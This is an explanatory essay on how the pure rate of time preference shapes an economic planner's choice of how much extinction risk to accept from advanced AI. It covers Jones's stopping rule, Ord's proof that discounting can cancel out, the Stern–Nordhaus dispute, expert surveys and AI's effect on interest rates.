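# How the pure rate of time preference changes the optimal speed of AI adoption

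## The planner's choice between growth and extinction risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make people far richer, but many AI researchers warn that it could also drive humanity extinct. Some economists therefore calculate when deploying it is worth the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI might raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the roughly 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years, at some risk of extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much of that risk a benevolent decision-maker would accept for faster growth, and how much they would pay to eliminate it.

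All of these calculations depend on the pure rate of time preference, ρ (rho), which is the annual rate at which a decision-maker discounts future welfare only because it comes later. At a ρ of 3 percent, a good year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as the same year today. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord (2024) defines ρ as the discount that remains after allowing for other reasons to discount the future: people may be richer, so an extra dollar does less for them; a promised benefit may never arrive; or society may have died out. Economists who infer ρ from interest rates and saving usually estimate it at 1 to 3 percent, while most philosophers put it at or near zero.

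### Adding up the future

The models share an imaginary figure, the social planner, who cares about everyone's welfare and controls the technology. Nobody holds this job. The planner is a way of working out what would be best, as distinct from what companies and governments are likely to do. The planner values the whole future with one formula:

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, summed from today (t = 0) to infinity

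The integral is easiest to read from the right. Consumption per person at time t is c(t). The function u converts that consumption into flow utility, a typical person's wellbeing per year. N(t) is the number of people alive, so N(t)u(c(t)) is everyone's combined wellbeing at that moment. The discount factor, e^(−ρt), starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate ρ. The integral adds up the results over all future time.

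Population growth offsets discounting. If people are born at a rate b and die at a rate m, the population grows at b − m, so the planner's weight on the future shrinks only at the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m. If ρ is 1 percent and the population grows by half a percent a year, the effective rate is half a percent. When utility per person is constant, this rate must be above zero. Otherwise total discounted utility is infinite and the planner cannot rank one future against another.

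Multiplying by N(t) is also a moral choice, because it counts a world with twice as many equally happy people as twice as good. A planner who cares about average welfare leaves N(t) out. Growiec and Prettner write down both versions and name them after the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham (total) and John Stuart Mill (average).

Extinction sets N(t) to zero, and with it every later term in the formula. The planner adds no further penalty for the end of the species and gives no credit for anything machines might do afterward. As Jones points out, this makes the planner indifferent between one person in ten dying and a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each individual faces the same odds either way. Many people feel that the second is much worse, and a planner who shared that feeling would be more cautious than the ones in these models.

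Extinction risk takes two forms. A one-time risk, δ, is the probability that deploying AI causes extinction at the moment of deployment; the planner multiplies the value of the future with AI by 1 − δ. A hazard rate, h, is the chance per year of extinction, given survival so far. (Jones uses δ for both, in different parts of the same paper.) If h is constant, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−ht), and multiplying this by the discount factor gives e^(−(ρ+h)t). A constant hazard therefore has the same effect as raising ρ by h. However, better policy might change h, because it measures how dangerous the world is rather than how the planner values the future.

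### How much of the total lies far ahead

If population and flow utility stay constant forever, with no risk of extinction, the whole future is worth 1/ρ years of present utility, where ρ is the pure rate of time preference. The share of that value lying more than T years ahead is e^(−ρT).

| ρ | Value of the whole future, in years of present utility | Share lying more than 100 years ahead | Value of everything after year 500 |
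|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 5% | about 5 minutes |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | about 8 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | about 607 years |

The last column extends an example from Ord, in which a ρ of 1 percent makes harm that begins in 500 years and lasts for a billion years less bad than a single year of the same harm today. At 3 percent the future harm counts for almost nothing, while at 0.1 percent it is more than 600 times as bad as that single year.

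The most patient planner in the table therefore loses thirty times as much from extinction today as the least patient one. Part of this gap depends on assuming that civilisation is otherwise safe, since a patient planner has a great deal to lose only if humanity was likely to last. If civilisation faces a hazard of 1 percent a year from other causes, the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent discounts at a total of 1.1 percent, and the share of value lying more than a century away falls from 90 percent to 33 percent.

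### What extra consumption is worth

On the other side of the gamble is wealth, and its value depends on the shape of u. Economists usually choose a function with a single parameter for curvature, γ (gamma):

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of the next dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The constant ū sets the level of utility relative to death, which counts as zero. For γ above 1, the consumption term is always negative, so without ū the planner would rate every life as worse than no life and would prefer extinction. Growiec and Prettner handle the same problem by measuring consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and setting utility to zero at that minimum.

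When γ = 2, the function becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility rises towards ū without ever passing it. Utility has this ceiling for every γ above 1, and economists call such utility bounded. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and can reach any level with enough consumption, although it rises very slowly in the logarithmic case (γ = 1).

To find out how close people already are to the ceiling, the planner needs to know how good life is now. The models take this from the value of a year of life:

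v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u(c) is the utility of living one more year and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of the year in dollars, and dividing again by average consumption, c, converts that value into years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old in the United States. Economists estimate such values from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

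That value of 6 determines ū. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's flow utility is 6, and it cannot exceed 7 when γ = 2 or 6.5 when γ = 3. Even if AI raised consumption to infinity at once (the singularity case), a year of life would improve by only a sixth when γ = 2 and a twelfth when γ = 3. Under logarithmic utility, a year of life could become twice as good, but only if consumption rose about 400-fold.

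When γ is 1 or above, the value of a year of life also rises with income, because each extra dollar matters less while the year matters as much as before. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) traces this idea to 2007 work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones on why richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health. Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner later applied it to dangerous technologies.

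Growiec and Prettner run their calculations for values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, which agree with most estimates of how individuals behave. They also warn that the model uses γ both to describe how a person spreads consumption over time and to set humanity's willingness to accept extinction risk, though nobody has shown that the two are linked. Applying the estimates to the ceiling is a further extrapolation, because they come from ordinary differences in income and the ceiling concerns consumption far beyond anything people have experienced.

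### Risk, delay and pace

With these pieces the planner can compare a world with AI to one without. If the only options are to deploy AI now or never, the planner computes the value of the future without it, U₀, and the value with it if all goes well, U₁. Deployment is worthwhile when (1 − δ)U₁ exceeds U₀. The largest acceptable one-time risk is the risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

If AI would make the future worth 25 percent more, for instance, the cutoff is 20 percent.

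Bostrom separates this choice from the decision about when to deploy advanced AI. The planner can wait, since safety research may lower the danger each year. Bostrom compares this to a patient with heart disease who puts off a risky operation in the hope of a better surgeon, but could die of the disease in the meantime. The optimal delay is the number of years of waiting that maximises expected welfare. It depends on how fast the one-time risk of deployment falls and on the background risk, meaning the danger people or civilisation face each year without advanced AI. It also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are already alive, so the formula leaves out births and every year of waiting shrinks the population that can benefit.

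Deployment can also be gradual. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, in which the planner decides how many of them should use the new technology at each date. Society does not know at first whether the technology will cause a disaster, but learns over time. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) poses a similar problem over two periods, with a rate of adoption between 0 and 1 that represents how widely people use AI. In both papers, the planner subtracts the harm from the benefits of AI and society survives, so their conclusions about pace apply to extinction only with some care.

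### The usual expectation about impatience

Most people who follow the argument over AI would guess that ρ decides it. Ord states a general form of this view, that sharp disagreements about trading economic benefits against existential risk almost always come from disagreements about ρ. The two camps do seem to use different rates. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden 2024), a guide to Jones's paper for non-economists, puts the rates applied in the United States and Britain at roughly 2 to 4 percent. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, generally choose less than 1 percent. The claim to be tested is that an impatient planner, who would lose 33 years of present utility to extinction, will accelerate, and that a patient one, who would lose 1,000 years, will pause.

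A high ρ shrinks the loss from extinction, but it also shrinks the benefits of AI, because both lie in the future. The risk cutoff depends only on the ratio of U₀ to U₁, and ρ enters both, so ρ moves the cutoff only if it shrinks one by a larger proportion than the other. In Jones's simplest model, ρ cancels out.

Waiting is different because its losses and benefits fall at different times. If AI would bring a lasting improvement, a year's delay gives up one year of that improvement soon, but raises the odds that everything later goes well. Lowering ρ gives more weight to the later benefit and leaves the early loss nearly unchanged, so it favours delay, as is usually expected. But if civilisation is in danger while it waits, delay also puts everything later at risk, and a lower ρ gives more weight to that loss too.

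With gradual adoption, the effect of patience depends largely on how society learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, even if few sectors use the technology, while in Gans's main model it comes only from use. In Gans's model, part of the benefit of early adoption is therefore knowledge that is useful later, so patience is a reason to adopt sooner if the planner can still reverse course.

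## Market-based and near-zero rates of time preference

The dispute over ρ starts from a formula that both sides accept. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much of its income a society should save. Suppose people give up a dollar of consumption today and invest it at a real return r, meaning the return after inflation. A year later they have more than a dollar, but two things reduce its value. Welfare a year away counts for less, by ρ. People are also richer by then, so an extra dollar does less for them: if consumption per person grows at a rate g, the benefit of an extra dollar falls by γg a year, where γ is the curvature of utility. Society is saving the right amount when the return just makes up for both:

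r = ρ + γg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. If r is higher than the right-hand side, saving more would raise total welfare, and if r is lower, society is saving too much.

### What returns reveal about impatience

Suppose capital earns 5 percent a year and consumption grows at 2 percent. Then ρ + 2γ must equal 5. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), ρ is 3 percent. With γ = 2 it is 1 percent, and with γ = 2.45 it is 0.1 percent. All of these pairs fit the market data equally well, so an economist has to choose γ on other grounds before inferring ρ. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier proposals for γ that range from 0.5 to 4, which in this example would put ρ between 4 and −3 percent.

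The implied ρ also depends on the choice of r. Five percent is a plausible return on business investment, but part of it compensates investors for risk. Government bonds are safer, and Drupp and colleagues put their average real return worldwide from 1900 to 2016 at about 1.8 percent. With γ = 1 and 2 percent growth, that return implies a ρ of −0.2 percent, which would mean that people care slightly more about the future than the present. More likely, the return is low because people who are unsure how fast their incomes will grow save more. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowers the return on safe assets by about one percentage point on a global average. The usual market-based values of 1 to 3 percent therefore depend on judgements about risk and curvature as well as on observed returns.

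### Nordhaus, Stern and the philosophers

The best-known dispute over these rates concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, discounted future money at a central rate of 1.4 percent a year, while the Yale economist William Nordhaus arrived at a long-term rate of 4.5 percent. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $249 today at Stern's rate and about $12 at Nordhaus's. Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent and Nordhaus set it at 1.5 percent in his 2008 climate model, so ρ accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between their discount rates and γg accounts for the rest.

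Nordhaus argues for using market returns largely because a government that spends $100 on preventing future damage could invest it instead. At 5 percent, the money would grow to about $13,000 in a century, so a project that brings the people of that time only $400 leaves them worse off than investing would, even if nobody discounts their welfare. Another argument is that planners should respect what people want. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace this argument to Ramsey's own paper. The long-term interest rate depends on the marginal saver, who is indifferent between saving and borrowing at that rate, and a planner who sets ρ to zero overrides that person's impatience.

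Ramsey nevertheless thought that ρ would be zero in an ideal world. He called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen developed the case in a 1992 essay. They argued that the usual reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and the greater wealth of later generations, are distinct from time itself, and that a planner should allow for each of them directly without counting later people's welfare for less.

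On this view, the investment argument shows only that a planner should choose the investment with the highest return. The argument also assumes that someone will invest the money and pass on the proceeds, and it is weak when applied to extinction, because no fund can compensate people who never exist. The marginal saver's behaviour is also weak evidence about ethics, since people who spend now and save less are mostly giving up their own later consumption rather than the lives of strangers.

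Defenders of a positive ρ reply that a ρ of zero would require absurd sacrifices. In the simplest model, every dollar saved earns 5 percent forever. A planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would then save 40 percent of income at a ρ of 3 percent, but 98 percent at a ρ of 0.1 percent. Raising γ to 2.45 while keeping ρ at 0.1 percent brings the saving rate back to 40 percent, because the planner cares less about making rich descendants richer.

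But a high γ also has awkward consequences, as Stern and Taylor pointed out when Nordhaus defended one. With γ = 3, a dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as it does for the rich person. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would be worthwhile even if more than 99 percent of it were lost on the way, and Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus supported redistribution on that scale. With γ = 2.45, the tolerable loss is still 98 percent. Their objection therefore also applies to a planner who combines a near-zero ρ with a 5 percent market return.

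Some philosophers defend a preference for nearer generations. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss an argument by Andreas Mogensen that people alive today may care more about the next generation, who are their children, than about remote descendants, much as a parent may favour a child over a stranger. Mogensen accepts that this preference depends on distance in the family tree rather than in time. The argument might justify some discounting, but it gives no obvious reason for a constant annual rate, let alone one that matches bond market rates.

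Stern's 0.1 percent represents the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given year, which adds up to roughly one in ten over a century. In the terms used here, it is a hazard rate, h, and Stern's ρ is zero. Parfit objected even to this use of a discount rate, arguing that a planner should include the chance of extinction directly when calculating the expected results of each option. Beard and Kaczmarek observe that both methods give the same result, provided that the rate covers only background risk. Any risk that depends on the planner's own choice should be counted among the expected harms of that choice, so a planner deciding whether to deploy AI should not include the risk from AI in the discount rate.

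### What experts and governments use

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, asking about public projects with effects more than a century ahead. Of the 627 people they approached, 185 gave numerical answers.

| Recommended or forecast value | Mean | Median | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
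| Curvature of utility (γ) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Real risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 2% | 2% |
| Discount rate for money | 2.3% | 2% | 2% |

The mean for ρ is more than twice the median because a few respondents chose high values, up to 8 percent, while 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that experts broadly agree on a zero or near-zero rate. The responses also do not fit the view that economists favor rates of 1 to 3 percent, since half of these specialists chose 0.5 percent or less.

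The respondents agreed much more about the discount rate for money, and more than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable. Under the Ramsey rule, their own values for ρ, γ and growth imply an average of about 3.5 percent, over a percentage point higher than the average they recommended, so they did not base their recommendations on that rule. Many of their comments attributed the difference to uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of nature. Most wanted to combine ethics with market evidence, and on average they gave ethics about 60 percent of the weight.

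Official discount rates also apply to money, so they correspond to the whole of ρ + γg. The British Treasury's rate of 3.5 percent, adopted in 2003, combines a time preference of 1.5 percent with a γ of 1 and growth of 2 percent. The Treasury has attributed about one percentage point of the time preference to the risk of catastrophe, which leaves a pure rate of about 0.5 percent, the same as the median expert's. In the United States, the budget office's 2023 guidance used a rate of 2 percent, but an executive order of January 2025 required the office to bring back its 2003 guidance, which used 3 percent (based on government bonds) and 7 percent (based on private capital). The 2 to 4 percent that Houlden gives for the two countries is not comparable with a longtermist's ρ of less than 1 percent, because much of the gap is an allowance for growth, which a longtermist could accept in full.

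### Three ways to lower ρ

Because ρ is tied to γ and r, "lowering ρ from 3 percent to 0.1 percent" can describe quite different changes to a model.

An economist can hold γ fixed while lowering the rate of time preference. With γ = 1 and 2 percent growth, the return that the planner requires then falls from 5 percent to 2.1 percent. If capital still earns 5 percent, this planner believes that society saves far too little and should invest more in everything, not only in AI.

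For the model to keep matching a 5 percent return as ρ falls, γ must rise from 1 to 2.45. Utility then has an upper limit, which it does not have when γ is 1. The planner therefore gains less from the wealth that AI might create, and may accept less risk for this reason, which is unrelated to patience.

It is also possible to change only the planner's attitude to later generations and leave individuals as impatient as they were. Setting aside people already alive, the planner then values the future as

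W = ∫ e^(−ρₚs) · B(s) · U(s) ds

where B(s) is the number of people born at time s and U(s) is the lifetime welfare of each, with later years discounted back to birth at the individual's own rate, ρᵢ. The planner discounts between birth dates at ρₚ. If the two rates are equal, this reduces to a formula with a single ρ. Now let ρᵢ be 3 percent and ρₚ zero. A 20-year-old gives a year of life at 80 only 17 percent of the weight of a year now, and the planner goes along with that, but a child born a century from now counts as much as a child born today. Since individuals are as impatient as before, nothing in this change requires their saving, or the market return, to be different. The distinction matters most if AI would lengthen lives, because the extra years come late, where individual impatience has the largest effect.

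### How expectations about AI affect interest rates

So far r has served as evidence about impatience. But people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either expectation would reduce saving and push up long-term real interest rates. With ρ at 1 percent and γ = 1, growth of 1 percent a year goes with a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which they use as a benchmark for transformative AI, would go with a rate of 31 percent. A hazard of extinction adds to the rate just as impatience does:

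r = ρ + h + γg

This makes it risky to infer ρ from current markets. Suppose that ρ is 1 percent but investors come to expect a 2 percent chance of extinction each year. An economist who overlooked h would infer a ρ of 3 percent. A planner who adopted that figure would care less about the distant future, and so less about extinction, because investors had come to think extinction more likely. Overlooking a rise in expected growth would also make the inferred ρ too high.

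Interest rates have not come close to 31 percent. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. In the online essay where they first made their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that rates could be low either because transformative AI is decades away or because markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

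Yields have risen since the interview. By October 2026 the 10-year US Treasury yield, which includes compensation for inflation, had reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed a larger share to inflation and government deficits. Borrowing to pay for data centres also puts upward pressure on interest rates, though weaker housing investment is offsetting it for now, according to Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. All of these forces can affect rates without any change in how impatient people are.

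The most direct test so far, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), points the other way. It examined US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. In a standard model with γ = 2, the fall would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to very large shifts in expectations, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves treat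 the model's assumptions as implausible.

In other models, good news about AI can lower safe interest rates without lowering expected growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) excerpts work by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of bonds may gain little, and the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which puts strong upward pressure on rates.

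Uncertainty about growth also affects interest rates. Wachter and Wachter infer from the scale of AI investment that long-term growth will average about 7 percent, but with so much risk that the risk-free rate rises by only half a percentage point. Under the simple Ramsey rule with γ = 1, raising growth from 2 to 7 percent would increase the rate by five points. An economist trying to remove the effect of AI from today's rates would not know the size or even the sign of the correction.

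Returns from before the AI boom avoid that problem, but ρ and γ are again hard to separate. In principle, comparing countries and periods could separate them, because r rises by γ percentage points for each extra point of growth. Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, found a weak or even negative link.

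## When the rate of time preference makes no difference

Economists cannot determine ρ from market data, and they disagree with philosophers about what it should be. This disagreement does not matter in the simplest model in Jones's paper, where a planner with a ρ of 3 percent makes the same decision about AI as one with a ρ of 0.1 percent.

### How long to run the AI

The planner in this model chooses how long to leave an advanced AI running. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a hazard rate h of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−hT). The planner then switches the AI off, and consumption stays at its new level forever.

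Jones also assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, at the moment of the decision. T is therefore a measure of how heavily the planner uses AI, and nobody has to live through the T years to get the benefit. For a constant population of N people, a constant flow utility of u(c) is worth N·u(c)/ρ in total, so expected welfare is

EU = e^(−hT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The best T is the point where a little more use would add as much as it puts at risk. Differentiating with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives

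(N/ρ) · e^(−hT) · [g·c·u′(c) − h·u(c)] = 0

The terms outside the square brackets are never zero, so the planner can divide them out, and both ρ and N disappear. Rearranging the rest gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/h

The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/h years of consumption.

Suppose that g is 10 percent, h is 1 percent and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. At a ρ of 3 percent, the future is equivalent to 33 undiscounted years. Another year of AI makes everyone permanently 10 percent richer, a gain of 3.3 years of consumption per person. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing those 33 years of life, each worth 6 years of consumption, for an expected loss of 2. At a ρ of 0.1 percent, the gain is 100 and the loss is 60. The loss is 60 percent of the gain at either rate, so both planners switch the AI on. Steady population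 growth only lowers the effective discount rate, and a constant risk of extinction from other causes only raises it, so neither changes the decision.

Jones calculates the results for growth of 10 percent a year:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of use at h = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | Years of use at h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
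| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

When h is 1 percent, g/h is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, that value rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

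When h is 2 percent, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a hazard rate of g/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Curvature affects how long to run the AI, but not whether to start. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration, so the table is a poor guide to how much risk to take, but it does show how sensitive the answer is to the hazard rate. Under logarithmic utility, raising the annual risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the optimal policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to never using the AI.

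Faster growth matters much less when utility is bounded. Houlden considers an AI that delivers 30 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent, so the planner stops using it when a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption. With γ = 1, the planner uses the AI for 80 years and accepts a 55 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner uses it for 5 years and accepts a risk of just under 5 percent, hardly more than at 10 percent growth. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today and γ is below about 0.83, that value falls as people get richer, so a planner who has reason to start never has reason to stop.

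People in this model can still disagree about whether to switch on the AI because they consume different amounts, not because some are more impatient. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble. If γ is 2 and the hazard is 2 percent, anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year would want to switch on an AI that the average American, who consumes $40,000, should refuse.

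### Ord's proof

Ord found that the cancellation needs very few of Jones's assumptions. Let d(t) be the weight that the planner gives to welfare at time t. It could shrink at a constant rate, at a rate that changes over time, or in any other pattern. Let N(t) be the population, u(t) the flow utility people would have without AI, and S(t) the probability that humanity survives all other dangers until t. Suppose that humanity survives the deployment of AI with probability s, and that AI then multiplies flow utility at every date by the same factor, k. The proof takes three lines:

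1. Without AI, the future is worth V = ∫ d(t)·S(t)·N(t)·u(t) dt.
2. With AI, if all goes well, it is worth ∫ d(t)·S(t)·N(t)·k·u(t) dt = kV.
3. Extinction is worth zero, so deployment is worthwhile when s·kV > V, which means when s > 1/k.

Discounting, population and later risk affect the decision only through V, and V cancels. The risk cutoff, δ*, is 1 − 1/k.

If AI would make life twice as good (k = 2), the cutoff is a 50 percent chance of survival. At a 60 percent chance, the future is worth 33 years of present utility without AI and 0.6 × 2 × 33, or 40, with it to the planner with a ρ of 3 percent. To the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent, it is worth 1,000 years without AI and 1,200 with it, so both planners deploy. At a 40 percent chance, the future with AI is worth only 27 years to the first planner and 800 to the second, so both refuse.

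Jones's model is a special case in which utility is constant before and after the change. Under logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts flow utility from 6 to 10, so k is 1.67 and the cutoff is a 40 percent risk. That cutoff applies to a planner who must take the whole gain or none of it. The planner in Jones's table accepts a risk of only 33 percent because that planner can stop at any point, and does so once further use would lower expected utility.

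The result also holds if the catastrophe is less severe than extinction. Suppose failure leaves people with a fixed fraction, r, of the welfare they would have had at each date. Deployment is then worthwhile when s exceeds (1 − r)/(k − r), which still does not depend on ρ. With k = 2 and r = 0.5, the chance of success must exceed one in three.

Ord concedes that the rule is in some ways obvious, since calling a life twice as good arguably means that one would accept a 50 percent chance of death to get it. The rule is harder to accept when k is 10, because a tenfold improvement would justify a 90 percent chance of extinction. In Jones's model, higher consumption alone could hardly make life ten times better, so something else would have to contribute. When γ is 2, flow utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so k never exceeds 7/6 and the cutoff never exceeds about 14 percent. Even under logarithmic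 utility, a k of 10 would require consumption to rise by a factor of more than 10²³.

### What brings the rate back

The proof assumes that k is the same at every date. If AI's advantage varies over time, the planner needs an average of k, weighted by the share of V at each date. Lowering ρ shifts weight towards the distant future, which raises the average if the gains come late and lowers it if they come early. The table shows the cutoffs for three patterns, assuming a constant population, constant utility without AI and no other risk of extinction.

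| Effect of AI on life | Cutoff at ρ = 3% | Cutoff at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as good forever | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as good for 50 years, then the same as without AI | 44% | 5% |
| No better for 50 years, then twice as good forever | 18% | 49% |

In published models, AI's advantage over ordinary growth can widen or fade over time. With logarithmic utility, the gap in utility between an economy growing at 30 percent and one growing at 1.75 percent keeps widening. Growiec and Prettner find that the tolerable risk of immediate extinction then rises from 34 percent when ρ is 5 percent to 88 percent when ρ is 0.2 percent. With bounded utility, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI's advantage fades, which is why ρ matters again in Jones's richer model.

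AI might also change the size of the population. A one-time jump doesn't affect the result, since a planner who adds up everyone's welfare can treat a doubling of the population as another factor of 2. Houlden extends Jones's model by letting the population grow at a rate n while the AI runs, and the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(h − n). Each percentage point of population growth offsets a percentage point of extinction risk, so an AI with a hazard of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent is as acceptable as one with a hazard of 1 percent and no population growth. ρ still cancels in this case, but it matters if AI permanently changes the population's growth rate, for instance by lengthening lives, because the gap between the populations with and without AI then widens every year.

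Later extinction risk cancels out of the comparison only if deployment leaves it unchanged. Suppose that AI doubles flow utility but also adds a hazard of 0.1 percent a year forever. If there are no other dangers, the future with AI is worth 2ρ/(ρ + 0.001) times the future without it. When ρ is 3 percent, that ratio is 1.94, and the planner would still accept a launch risk of up to 48 percent. When ρ is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 1, so the added hazard offsets the entire gain and the planner would accept no launch risk. An AI that made the world safer from pandemics or nuclear war would appeal more to a patient planner than to an impatient one.

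A related problem affects technological progress in general. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines moving all progress forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, it gives up a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. If moving progress forward also brings the end a year closer, perhaps by leading sooner to a lethal invention, humanity loses a year and gets no extra year in return. A planner with a ρ of zero must count that as a loss, but an impatient planner may count it as a gain because the good years come sooner and the missing year is too far away to matter. Ord takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, but argues that the habit of discounting welfare has helped to hide the question.

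The proof also compares deploying AI now with never deploying it, which is seldom the choice people are debating. Ord observes that those most worried about extinction mostly want AI developed more slowly and carefully. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but would be foolish to do so next to a shop selling it for a dollar. Likewise, a 50 percent risk may be worth taking for a life twice as good, but it would be a very bad choice if a few years of safety work could reduce the risk to 5 percent. Ord acknowledges that whether to accept years of delay for a lower risk does depend on discounting.

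The result also depends on ethical assumptions. V has to be finite, which rules out a ρ of zero if a constant population lives equally well forever. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, avoids this problem by considering only futures that end. With any end date, however distant, the proof works at a ρ of zero. The planner must also be able to assign welfare to particular dates and add it up. This works for total welfare and for the average welfare at each moment, summed over time. It does not work for the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because people who lived before an extinction would still count towards that average.

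### The same decision, different stakes

Under these conditions, two planners who disagree about ρ will agree on whether to deploy but disagree on how much is at stake. In the example with k = 2 and a 60 percent chance of survival, deployment gains about 7 years of present utility for the planner with a ρ of 3 percent and 200 years for the planner with a ρ of 0.1 percent. If the true chance is only 40 percent, they lose those same amounts. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about eight months of present utility to the impatient planner and 20 years to the patient one. They could therefore agree on whether to deploy a given AI system and still disagree about how much to spend on making it safer.

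*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that the optimal amount depends on how effectively money reduces the risk, how large the risk is, and the discounted value of the life that people would otherwise lose. Discounting does not cancel here, because people give up consumption now to protect later years. Jones assumes the danger arrives after ten years. Over that time, welfare keeps 74 percent of its weight at a ρ of 3 percent and 99 percent at 0.1 percent, a modest difference. Including the welfare of future generations, which Jones's baseline leaves out, could make the difference much larger. Even without them, optimal spending in the baseline is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, given a 1 percent risk of extinction, half of which spending could eliminate.

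## The largest one-time risk worth accepting for faster growth

The rate of time preference cancels out when AI improves every future year in the same proportion, but not when AI speeds up growth, because the gains from faster growth build up over time. If AI raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, people would notice little in the first month. After nine years they would be about twice as rich as they would have been without AI, and after a century about 3,000 times as rich. How much better their lives would be depends on the curvature of utility, γ.

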